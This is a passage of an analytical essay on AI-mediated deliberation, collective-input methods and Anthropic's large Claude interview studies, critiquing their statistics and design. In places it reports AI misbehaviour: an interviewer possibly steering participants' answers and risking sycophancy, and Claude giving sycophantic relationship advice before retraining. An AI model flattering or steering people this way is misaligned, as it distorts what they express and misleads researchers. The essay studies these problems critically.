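In symbols, let *N* be the set of *n* people, *W* the slate of *k* statements, and *u*ᵢ(*α*) the rating that person *i* would give statement *α*. A matching *ω* assigns each person a statement *ω*(*i*) from the slate, so that each statement gets *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down. The slate satisfies the condition if there is a matching for which no group *S* ⊆ *N*, statement *α* and level *θ* meet all three of these requirements:

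- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*
- *u*ᵢ(*α*) ≥ *θ* for every *i* in *S*
- *u*ᵢ(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for every *i* in *S*

The statement *α* can be any statement on the topic, including one that nobody has written, so the guarantee is much stronger than one that covers only the participants' own proposals.

To achieve this, the model looks for the statement that some group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible, judged by the lowest rating in the group. The procedure assigns the statement to the 20 people who like it best and sets them aside, and the model repeats the search with the remaining 80.

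To see why this works, suppose the procedure overlooked a group of 20 who would all rate some statement *α* at 5 or higher. The whole group was still available at the start of the round in which its first member dropped out, so the model could have chosen *α*. It must therefore have chosen a statement that 20 people rate at 5 or higher, and the person who dropped out was one of those 20. So that person was not overlooked, which contradicts the assumption.

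The proof assumes that the language model can predict exactly how every participant would rate any statement and can find the best statement among all possible ones. The guarantee can fail if the model can't process everyone's answers at once. However, Fish and colleagues show that a random sample of participants is enough, with high probability, as long as people's preferences aren't unrealistically complicated.

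They tested the assumption about predictions with GPT-4o and 100 US residents, who answered open questions about abortion and rated five example statements from 0 to 6. The model's predictions of ratings it hadn't seen were off by an average of 0.93 points. When two actual ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. The assumption about finding the best statement can't be checked directly, because nobody knows what the best possible statement is.

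*Generative Social Choice* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, gives a weaker guarantee for a model that makes mistakes. If predicted ratings are wrong by at most *β* levels and generated statements fall short of the best by at most *δ* levels, an overlooked group may lose up to 2*β* + *δ* levels. With *β* = 1 and *δ* = 0, people who could all have had a statement they rate 6 might be left with ones they rate 4. The abortion study's average error of 0.93 almost certainly includes many errors larger than one level, so its guarantee would be weaker than in this example.

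In August 2024, Fish and colleagues ran the whole procedure on the 100 residents' answers and had 100 new people rate the five resulting statements. Eighty-four of the raters said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The researchers assigned the statements after seeing the ratings, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating. The result shows that most raters could be matched with one of the five statements that suited them, but not that the model could have predicted who would like which statement.

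### Where influence can enter

The format of the value cards in a moral graph can change what people appear to want. The interviewer doesn't accept "Abortion is murder" as a value and keeps asking until the participant names something they pay attention to in their own choices. One criterion from the study is that the AI should help a girl considering an abortion find people with more wisdom and life experience. Someone who opposes abortion might sincerely approve of that, but it leaves out their judgment that abortion is wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts between values are illusory because one side is only a slogan, but in some cases the format may have just removed what people disagreed about.

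The study found no correlation between starting with ideological statements and feeling less well represented by one's values. This suggests these participants didn't feel the interviewer was trying to convert them. A more direct test would be to show each person their first answer next to the finished card and ask which one the AI should follow.

The stories are a more obvious source of influence, because GPT-4 writes them to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by having the model write each story in both directions and randomly assigning people to one version. If 70% think that moving from "Protected evenings" to "Chosen work" is wise, and 65% think the same of the opposite move, their answers reflect the storytelling more than the values. The graph contained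 only one small loop of values that each seemed wiser than the last, which suggests that people judged consistently, though the model's own consistency would have the same effect if it mostly wrote stories in the direction it favoured.

The Habermas Machine can influence participants through its candidate statements, since they can choose only among the ones they see. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", and calculated how often a group's statements were on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. Groups with more such statements were not reliably more likely to move towards agreement (b = 0.11, standard error 0.07, p = 0.15).

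This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out a slant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. The positions on the line explain only 41% of the variation in people's own ratings, and such a noisy measure makes any real relationship look weaker. The test also compares groups with one another, so it would miss a slant that affected all of them equally.

A slant of that kind would matter most in the study's virtual citizens' assembly, where 200 people representative of the UK discussed nine questions over three weeks. On five questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues suggest that deliberation leads people to similar conclusions, but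 all the groups used the same machine, so its slant could also have contributed. But support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, so a simple left-wing slant can't explain all the changes.

Summaries can also leave out what matters to people. Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight the group statements gave to minority opinions. It was 29% in the initial statements, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and 36% in the revised ones, so the machine doesn't seem to leave out minority opinions. But the measure covers only how far a statement leans towards agreement or disagreement, and a statement can take a middle position while omitting the minority's main reason.

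Fish and colleagues' system condenses each person's answers into bullet points before it writes any statements. They designed it this way partly because they hoped it would reduce bias from people's writing styles. Their final test can't show what the bullet points left out, because the people who rated the slate of statements were not the ones whose answers the model had condensed.

The voting rule can decide the outcome even if the model has recorded everyone's preferences correctly. Suppose three people in the accountant's office like to leave early and two work late. The table shows how they would rate three rules for the assistant on a scale from 1 to 7.

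| Rule after six o'clock | The three who leave early | The two who work late | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every message | 7 | 2 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Hold everything except deadlines | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Hold nothing | 1 | 7 | 3.4 | 1 |

The Schulze method picks "Hold every message", because three of the five people prefer it to each alternative. The compromise would win under a rule that picks the highest average score, or one that protects the least satisfied person. Averaging is only valid if one person's 7 means the same as another's, and people can gain by exaggerating their scores. The Schulze method avoids these problems, but it doesn't take into account how much the two late workers dislike the winning rule.

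Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, write that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. They also report that, of all the machine's parts, the predicted rankings and the simulated vote contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. Removing the vote shows that it matters, but not which statement another rule would have chosen. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that every explicit rule enforces a particular idea of representation, though people can at least inspect the rule. If a developer just asks a chatbot to write a group statement, nobody knows how much weight it gives each participant.

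Some critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim for consensus, and that a machine built to maximise agreement may undermine people's autonomy in discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. That is possible, but the machine selects statements by predicting how much people will agree with them, so it will select a frank account of a conflict only if it predicts that participants will like it.

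*Computation and Deliberation*, a post by Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their participants miss body language and the chance to get to know one another. The reflector that Li and colleagues tested avoids this problem because people use it before they talk to each other.

### What approval shows

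All three studies report that people approved of the result, but this doesn't show that it was the right one, because people can be very satisfied with either of two different results. For comparison, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked it for five statements, with no voting procedure. Of the 100 raters, 78 said that their assigned statement from this slate captured their view excellently or exceptionally, compared with 84 for the official slate.

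Fish and colleagues also looked for people whom each slate had overlooked. For the official slate, the largest group whose members would all have been better served by a single statement from the comparison slate had five people. For the comparison slate, the equivalent group had nine. A violation of their condition requires 20, so neither slate failed, and the official one did better. But this check considered only the five statements on the other slate, whereas the guarantee covers every possible statement.

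Approval does rule out some failures. If the Habermas Machine had ignored what people wrote, or if the value cards had been unrecognisable, participants would probably have said so. But approval can't show that people would have rejected a result with a different slant. Researchers could test this by randomly splitting a population in two, running the process in each half with a different model, and asking everyone to rate both results without knowing which was theirs. If the two results recommended different things and both halves approved of both, their approval would be weak evidence of which one people wanted.

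### How AI developers have used public input

Anthropic's 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI gathered people's views through votes rather than conversations. Participants used the platform Pol.is to submit short statements about how an AI should behave and to vote on each other's statements. Anthropic looked for statements with support across groups that otherwise disagreed, and turned them into a *constitution*, a list of principles that a model uses to judge possible responses during training.

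Klingefjord and colleagues, who were proposing an alternative called the moral graph, criticise the resulting principles as vague. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Such a principle may win wide support because everyone can interpret it in their own way. To compare the methods, they ran two Pol.is exercises, including a replication of Anthropic's, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every question about its legitimacy. However, the moral graph participants had spent about 15 minutes with an interviewer who asked about their own lives, which may have made them feel well represented regardless of how their answers were used.

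OpenAI funded both the moral graph and the generative social choice research through a grant programme, but its own main exercise was a survey. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, a random ranking would agree about 50% of the time.

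OpenAI used the disagreements, many of which involved political or sexual content, to propose changes to the Model Spec. In one approach, a model suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

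A ranking of four responses shows which one a person prefers, but not which rule they would want a model to follow everywhere. Someone might like a frank answer to one political question and still oppose a rule that allowed millions of such answers. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged the responses without weighing such trade-offs, and that it didn't show them the final proposals. In earlier pilot studies, also with about 1,000 people, it had asked for opinions on proposed rules, so it could have asked these participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI says it needs more in-depth methods that give people more time to deliberate.

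### Language models as representatives

In every method so far, people still have to write, read and vote. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI mediators have reduced the work of mediating but not the work of participating, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people. The accountant could tell her representative what she wants, and it could negotiate with her colleagues' representatives while she worked.

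The Habermas Machine and generative social choice already represent people in a limited way by predicting how they would rate statements. In the Habermas Machine, participants then rank the winning statements themselves and can criticise one of them, so they can correct mistakes that would go uncorrected if representatives did everything.

Those mistakes don't necessarily cancel out in a large group. Suppose that 60% of people support a proposal and 40% oppose it. If representatives vote correctly for 60% of the supporters and 80% of the opponents, they vote correctly for 68% of people overall. But the proposal would get 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44% of the votes, so the majority would lose. Uneven errors are a realistic concern, since tests have found that digital twins are more accurate for some social groups than for others.

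A representative in a discussion also has to predict how the person would respond to a new argument. If the accountant's colleague points out that a client lost money because of a held message, her representative must predict whether this would change her mind. Simulations built from interviews overstated how strongly people reacted to short scenarios, so representatives might be persuaded more easily than the people they represent.

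*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A rule about AI produced this way could therefore underrepresent the people who trust AI least, and giving each participant an AI representative would do little to attract them.

As a safeguard for important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that people vote on the final slate alongside statements that participants wrote, and adopt the slate only if the votes reveal no overlooked group. People could also vote on an agreement between representatives. Voting would take the accountant a few minutes, and she could reject a rule she disliked. But unless she also saw the arguments that led to the rule, her vote would be a stated preference about a proposal she had just read.

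## What large deployed interview studies show

Anthropic's two interview studies only counted how many people gave each kind of answer; participants did not vote or negotiate. The second study is very large. The largest earlier qualitative studies Anthropic could find, an archive of Holocaust testimony and the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor", each had about 60,000 participants.

With 80,508 participants, chance alone would typically change a figure of 11% by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so any serious error must come from who took part, what the interviewer asked or how Claude coded the answers.

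### The trial with 1,250 professionals

Anthropic recruited 1,000 people from a general mix of occupations for its trial, along with 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. They came from crowdworking platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, but all had another main job. Anthropic published the transcripts with the participants' consent, so outside researchers can check how it coded them.

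In the general group, 86% said AI saves them time and 55% expressed anxiety about its effect on their future. All 125 creatives said they wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many also described AI making creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas. A report that covered only what the creatives wanted, or only what they did, would miss this conflict.

The trial's results can also be compared with data on how people use Claude. Of the participants, 65% said AI's main role was helping them with a task, and 35% said it was doing the task for them. In Anthropic's usage data, the corresponding figures were 47% and 49%. Part of this gap may come from counting people in the first case and tasks in the second, rather than from mistaken self-reports. Suppose nine people each work through one task with Claude, a tenth hands over nine tasks completely, and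 all ten describe their use accurately. Then 90% of them would say AI mainly helps them with tasks, but only 50% of the tasks would be collaborative.

After the interview, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% gave similar ratings for how well it had captured their thoughts. Because nearly all the ratings were high, researchers can't use them to tell good interviews from poor ones.

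### How the December 2025 study worked

Anthropic recruited for the larger study through a pop-up in Claude that invited people to a conversation about their vision for the future of AI. Participants needed a personal account at least two weeks old. They came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages, but nearly half were from North America (about 23,000) or Western Europe (about 15,000). About 2,000 were from Sub-Saharan Africa.

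The invitation could not reach people who avoid AI or had stopped using Claude, and it probably appealed most to users who already had something to say about AI's future. Anthropic acknowledges that participants were active users who found Claude valuable enough to keep using.

Four participants have published what they present as their full transcripts: @austegard.com, in *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*, and the authors behind *Interview with Claude* (2025), *what the ai* and *anthropic research subject #80,508*. All four transcripts open with the same message and have the same main questions in the same order:

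1. What did you last use an AI chatbot for?
2. If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI help you with?
3. When has AI felt like a step towards that vision?
4. How might AI develop in ways contrary to your vision or values?
5. Is there anything else that we should understand?

Near the end, the interviewer also returned to something the person had said earlier. Its opening message asked people not to share health details or other private information. Some people shared them anyway, but others may have left out wishes about their health, so the study may underestimate how common such wishes are.

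Claude then assigned each person one main wish.

| Main wish | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% |
| Life management | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

The other 1% expressed no vision. When the interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision, 81% said yes. People voiced 2.3 concerns on average. The most common were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). About 11% had no concerns.

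Many wishes fit more than one category. In *what the ai*, a programmer wants help with the technical side of 3D modelling, to make games more often and to learn the skills faster. That could count as creative expression or as learning and growth, and Claude had to choose one.

The interviewer can also influence which wish becomes the main one. @austegard.com wished for an AI that would remember and connect all his ideas, and for one that would do his household chores. The interviewer said it would focus on the first and never returned to the chores. A coder would probably choose the wish that takes up most of the transcript. The time freedom category includes time taken back from chores, so the interviewer may have steered this participant away from it.

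Anthropic's main report describes the coding but mentions no comparison with human coders, and it refers readers to an appendix for the methods. Other studies have made such comparisons. In the appendix to a 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic reported that people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time in every category it checked. Pew Research Center used GPT-4o to code open survey answers and found 89% agreement on 1,200 answers that people had also coded. Pew had repeatedly corrected its prompt using the same 1,200 answers, so agreement on new ones may be lower.

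Even fairly accurate coding can distort the results for a small category. Suppose Claude correctly identifies 80% of the people whose main wish is time freedom, but also puts 5% of everyone else in that category. If the true share is *t*, the published share will be 0.8*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*). A published share of 11.1% would then imply a true share of about 8.1%, and over a third of the people in the category would not belong there. These error rates are invented, but researchers could estimate the real ones by having people code a few hundred interviews.

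The same interviews also give different figures depending on how a concern is defined. In one part of Anthropic's report, 26.7% of people are concerned about unreliability. The figure is 37% in another part, where Claude looked for that concern anywhere in the interview. The share worried about work is 22.3% under "jobs and the economy" and 18% under "economic displacement". It is about 20% in published notes on the companion report, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*.

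### From productivity to family

The published shares don't show how many people moved from productivity to family or leisure after a probe, as the accountant did. Anthropic says only that 11% of people saw AI's productivity benefits as ultimately a way to make time for relationships and leisure. That figure appears to cover everyone in the time freedom category, which would include people who named their family straight away and people who wanted to travel or rest.

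As with the accountant, these people may have already had the wish they expressed, formed it while answering, or expressed it because the question invited it.

A few of the published quotations support the first reading. A Colombian office worker said of AI that "last Tuesday it allowed me to cook with my mother". A software engineer in Mexico said he now leaves work on time to collect his children. If these accounts are accurate, both had used the time for their families before anyone asked what it was for. A Japanese freelancer said he wanted time to read more books, which could equally be an old wish or one that occurred to him during the interview. But Claude helped select the quotations, so they can't show how common each case was.

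The wording of the probes supports the third reading. The interviewer asked @austegard.com what his wish would make possible "beyond just having better memory or organization", and what "larger hope or vision" was behind it. The interviewer in *Interview with Claude* used almost the same words. In *what the ai*, the interviewer asked what the help would "open up in your life". All three questions presuppose that something bigger lies behind the wish, so someone who only wants a better memory has to reject the question or think of something grander.

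In *Interview with Claude*, the interviewer went further. It told the participant that "the deeper goal" seemed to be freeing up mental bandwidth for the work that mattered, and asked whether that sounded right. The participant said yes. If Claude later coded this transcript for the participant's deeper goal, it would find one in words that another copy of Claude had supplied.

Yet none of these four people named family or leisure as their larger hope. @austegard.com wanted to connect scattered ideas, and the programmer wanted to make games. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the writer was asked what the help would "free you up to actually do", and replied that he wanted to be like a conductor, directing work he couldn't do alone. So the probes encourage people to name a larger purpose but don't determine which one. But people who publish their transcripts online are hardly typical,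 and all four already used AI for technical or creative projects.

The volunteer in that last transcript reread it three months later and was surprised by how little his thinking had changed. He still wanted to be the conductor. This comes close to reflective endorsement, because he had the interviewer's questions in front of him when he confirmed his answer. One volunteer is weak evidence about the other participants, but Anthropic could ask thousands of them to reread their own transcripts.

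The interviewer worded its probes differently for different people, so researchers could also learn a good deal from the existing transcripts by comparing the answers that followed each wording.

| Reading | What the transcripts should show |
|---|---|
| The person already wanted time with family | They mention family before the probe, or describe earlier choices that put family first |
| The person formed the wish while answering | Family first comes up after the probe, about equally often whichever way the interviewer worded it |
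| The question invited the answer | Family comes up more often after "What would that free you up to do?" than after a question about better work |

If two groups of 10,000 people had started with the same kind of wish but heard different probes, researchers could reliably detect a difference of just over one percentage point in the share who named family. However, the interviewer's wording depended on what people had said, so the groups might have differed before they heard the probes. Comparing only people with nearly identical first answers would reduce this problem, and randomly assigning the wording in the next study would remove it.

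Even a clear result for or against the third reading would leave Anthropic's broader conclusion in doubt. Anthropic says that most of the visions "collapse into an underlying desire" for AI to help people live better rather than just work faster, but almost any wish would fit that description, including a wish for better work. Professional excellence was the largest category, and Anthropic says that people who wanted more fulfilling work weren't trying to escape it. Anthropic also claims that about a third of the visions are about making room for life, but that figure includes financial independence. Without it, the share falls to about 25%, slightly less than the 27.5% who wanted professional excellence or help with a business.

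### Hopes and fears in the same person

Anthropic's other main finding is that people who hope for a benefit of AI are often the ones who fear the corresponding harm. For instance, people who value AI's emotional support are three times as likely as participants overall to worry about depending on it.

The interview may have produced some of this overlap, since it asked for a vision and then for developments contrary to it. Anthropic acknowledges this but argues that the order of the questions can't explain all of the overlap. If it did, the overlap should be about the same for all five pairs of hopes and fears, but it ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the expected level.

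For the emotional pair, 16% of people mentioned the benefit, 12% mentioned the harm and 22% mentioned at least one, so 16 + 12 − 22 = 6% mentioned both. If the two were unrelated, only 0.16 × 0.12 = 1.9% would have mentioned both. The ratio seems to be the actual share divided by this expected share, which gives about 3.

But this ratio depends heavily on how common each hope and fear is. Half of all participants mentioned saving time, so even if everyone who feared losing time to AI had also mentioned saving it, the ratio for that pair would be only 2, below the emotional pair's 3.0.

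A fairer test is to suppose that the questions produced exactly the same correlation, *φ*, in every pair. If a share *p* mention the benefit and a share *q* the harm, the ratio is

1 + *φ* √[(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / (*pq*)]

The last column of the table uses 0.25, the average correlation that Anthropic reports.

| Benefit and harm | Mention the benefit | Mention the harm | Highest possible ratio | Ratio if *φ* = 0.25 |
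|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and cognitive atrophy | 33% | 17% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Better decisions and unreliability | 22% | 37% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Emotional support and dependence | 16% | 12% | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Saving time and illusory productivity | 50% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Economic empowerment and displacement | 28% | 18% | 3.6 | 1.9 |

An identical effect in every pair would therefore produce ratios from 1.5 to 2.6, which is most of the range that Anthropic cites as evidence against such an effect.

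The correlations vary somewhat. Anthropic gives 0.16 for the economic pair, and the published shares imply about 0.34 for the emotional one. But the fourth question could produce that pattern too. Someone who wants an AI to confide in can easily imagine the opposite, confiding in it too much. The opposite is less obvious for someone who hopes to start a business with AI, because the people who lose their jobs would mostly be others.

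Anthropic also argues that enthusiasts admitted the downsides of their vision when they might have been expected to defend it. But the interviewer had asked them for downsides, and it could be persistent. When it asked @austegard.com what could go wrong, he first answered with technical ideas for improving AI's memory. It asked again, and he then listed his complaints about several companies' models.

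The differences between occupations are harder to explain by question order, since everyone had the same guide. Among entrepreneurs and other independent workers, 47% reported real economic gains from AI, compared with 14% of employees. The coding could contribute to this gap. Only about 11% of people stated their occupation outright, according to the notes on the companion report, so Claude inferred many of the others. It may have classed some people as entrepreneurs because they talked about making money with AI.

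Anthropic could check how much of the overlap is real by measuring how often hopes occur alongside unrelated fears. If people who value emotional support are also unusually likely to worry about unreliability, part of the overlap comes from talkative people mentioning more of everything. In a future study, it could also ask half of the participants, chosen at random, about their worries first, without referring to their vision.

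### Open questions and lists

*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a conventional survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which the polling company YouGov ran in November and December 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% were worried about AI causing job losses, almost three times the 22.3% who raised jobs and the economy in the interviews. Anthropic rightly compares only how the fears rank in the two studies.

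The studies asked about harms differently. The survey showed people 20 possible harms and asked them to mark those that concerned them and rate their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who chose one of the top four points, starting with "somewhat worried". Interview participants had to think of job losses themselves when asked what would go against their own vision. Someone who is somewhat worried about jobs may not think of them when the conversation has been about organising her calendar.

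The populations also differ. The survey included people who never use AI, and 70% of them were worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use it every day at work.

| | Open interview | List of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude users | 22.3% (North America: 24.6%) | No figure |
| American public | No figure | 64% (daily users at work: 54%) |

Each study fills one cell of the table, so the difference between their results combines the effects of format and population. If daily users at work resemble North American Claude users, then roughly speaking, the difference between 54% and 24.6% would come mainly from the format and wording, and the remaining ten points, a much smaller effect, from the population. But people who volunteer for an interview about AI may differ from other daily users, and a list may have a greater effect on people who have rarely thought about the subject.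 Randomly assigning Claude users and members of the public to either format would fill in the empty cells.

The two studies disagree even more about people's hopes. In the survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. In the interviews, only 9.4% had any form of societal transformation as their main wish. The survey asked about hopes for AI in general and allowed three answers, while the interviewer asked what AI could do for people in their own lives. Many people presumably want both medical cures and help with everyday tasks like email, and which of these a study reports as what people want from AI depends on the question.

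Neither format gave people information or opposing arguments, so neither result is a considered preference in the sense used by Brandt or Fishkin. The interviews are better evidence of what comes to mind when people think about their own lives, while the list is better evidence of how many people share a worry once they are reminded of it.

Anthropic also says that concern about jobs was the strongest predictor of how interviewees felt about AI overall. But Claude judged both the concern and the overall feeling from the same transcript, and someone who spends several minutes on job losses will sound more negative, whatever she thinks of AI on balance. Asking people at the end to rate their own feelings about AI would have avoided this.

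### The company as maker and interviewer

Anthropic makes Claude, uses it to interview Claude's users and code their answers, and chooses which results to publish. At each stage, the company has an interest in hearing that people value AI. This conflict of interest is a more specific concern than the objection that an AI interviewer has no standpoint of its own, because Anthropic does have one.

The conflict may have affected participants, who knew that the interviewer was Claude and that Anthropic would read their answers. This might have made some of them more polite. The interviewer also responded warmly to most of what they said, which risked sycophancy. But the published transcripts contain blunt criticism. @austegard.com called Claude's memory feature more of a hindrance than a help, and another participant told Anthropic that it didn't know everything.

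It may also affect the presentation. Anthropic removed the names of other companies' AI products from the interviews but left Claude's in many of the quotations it published. Readers see Claude named as the AI that helped someone reach a diagnosis, but they can't tell which rival products helped or failed people. Anthropic writes that its team's most common reaction was to be moved by Claude's effect on people's lives. But it also published a participant's statement that Claude had reinforced a false view of their family, and it reported overreliance and unreliability at length.

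In the survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution. The survey also found that 71% wanted the government to be involved in AI's development and regulation. Anthropic presents its own policy proposals as relevant to these findings. The proposals may be good, but people can want the government involved without supporting any particular plan.

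Outside researchers could address much of this concern by recoding the interviews. They can already do so for the trial. Anthropic has given three outside groups, including researchers at Stanford and Oxford, a way to analyse about 250,000 conversations from its April and May 2026 usage data. The groups chose their own questions, and the company could review their findings only for accuracy and for privacy, misuse and confidentiality risks. A similar arrangement for the 80,508 interviews would let someone without a stake in the result check how often people mentioned family before the interviewer asked.

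### Data terms and effects on Claude

The terms for the December 2025 interviews allow Anthropic to use the answers for research, publication and improving its models, and to store them for up to five years. Anthropic describes broader uses for interviews completed from 23 March 2026.

| | December 2025 | From 23 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see the data | Authorised Anthropic staff | Staff, and selected outsiders such as researchers or journalists |
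| Links to other data | Account information, in aggregated and anonymised form | Also aggregated summaries of how the person uses Claude |
| Repeat interviews | No specific provision | Anthropic may analyse them together to see how views change |

Anthropic says that any sharing outside the company will follow the choices people make during the session. Its supplementary privacy policy lists model training among the possible uses. Depending on the case, Anthropic's legal ground is consent, scientific research or its "legitimate interests", the last of which doesn't require the person's agreement.

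These terms would allow some of the tests that the December study lacks. Repeat interviews could show whether a wish lasts, and usage summaries could show whether people who say they want to learn a skill keep asking Claude to do the task for them. But the terms may also make people less candid. For example, the accountant might not mention how little she sees of her children if she thinks a journalist could read her answers.

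Much less is known about how the interviews affect Claude. Anthropic's published accounts of the two studies don't identify any resulting change in the model. The link to training is clearer in Anthropic's research on ordinary conversations, which identified the situations in which Claude was most sycophantic when people sought personal guidance. Anthropic created training data based on those situations, and Claude Opus 4.7 then gave sycophantic relationship advice about half as often as the previous version. Interview findings could enter training in the same way, but a wish for more family time is much harder to turn into training examples than a pattern of flattery. It's unclear, for instance, whether Claude should tell the accountant to stop work at six or just answer her e-mail faster.

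When Anthropic published the December results, it announced another interview study, on whether Claude improves people's lives over time in the ways they want. It planned to start with a small group of users. In June 2026, Anthropic's page about the interviewer still listed only the trial and the December study as published research.

The new study would need to follow up with people who stop using Claude as well as with active users. Otherwise it could miss someone like the accountant, who might rarely open the app once she has her evenings back.
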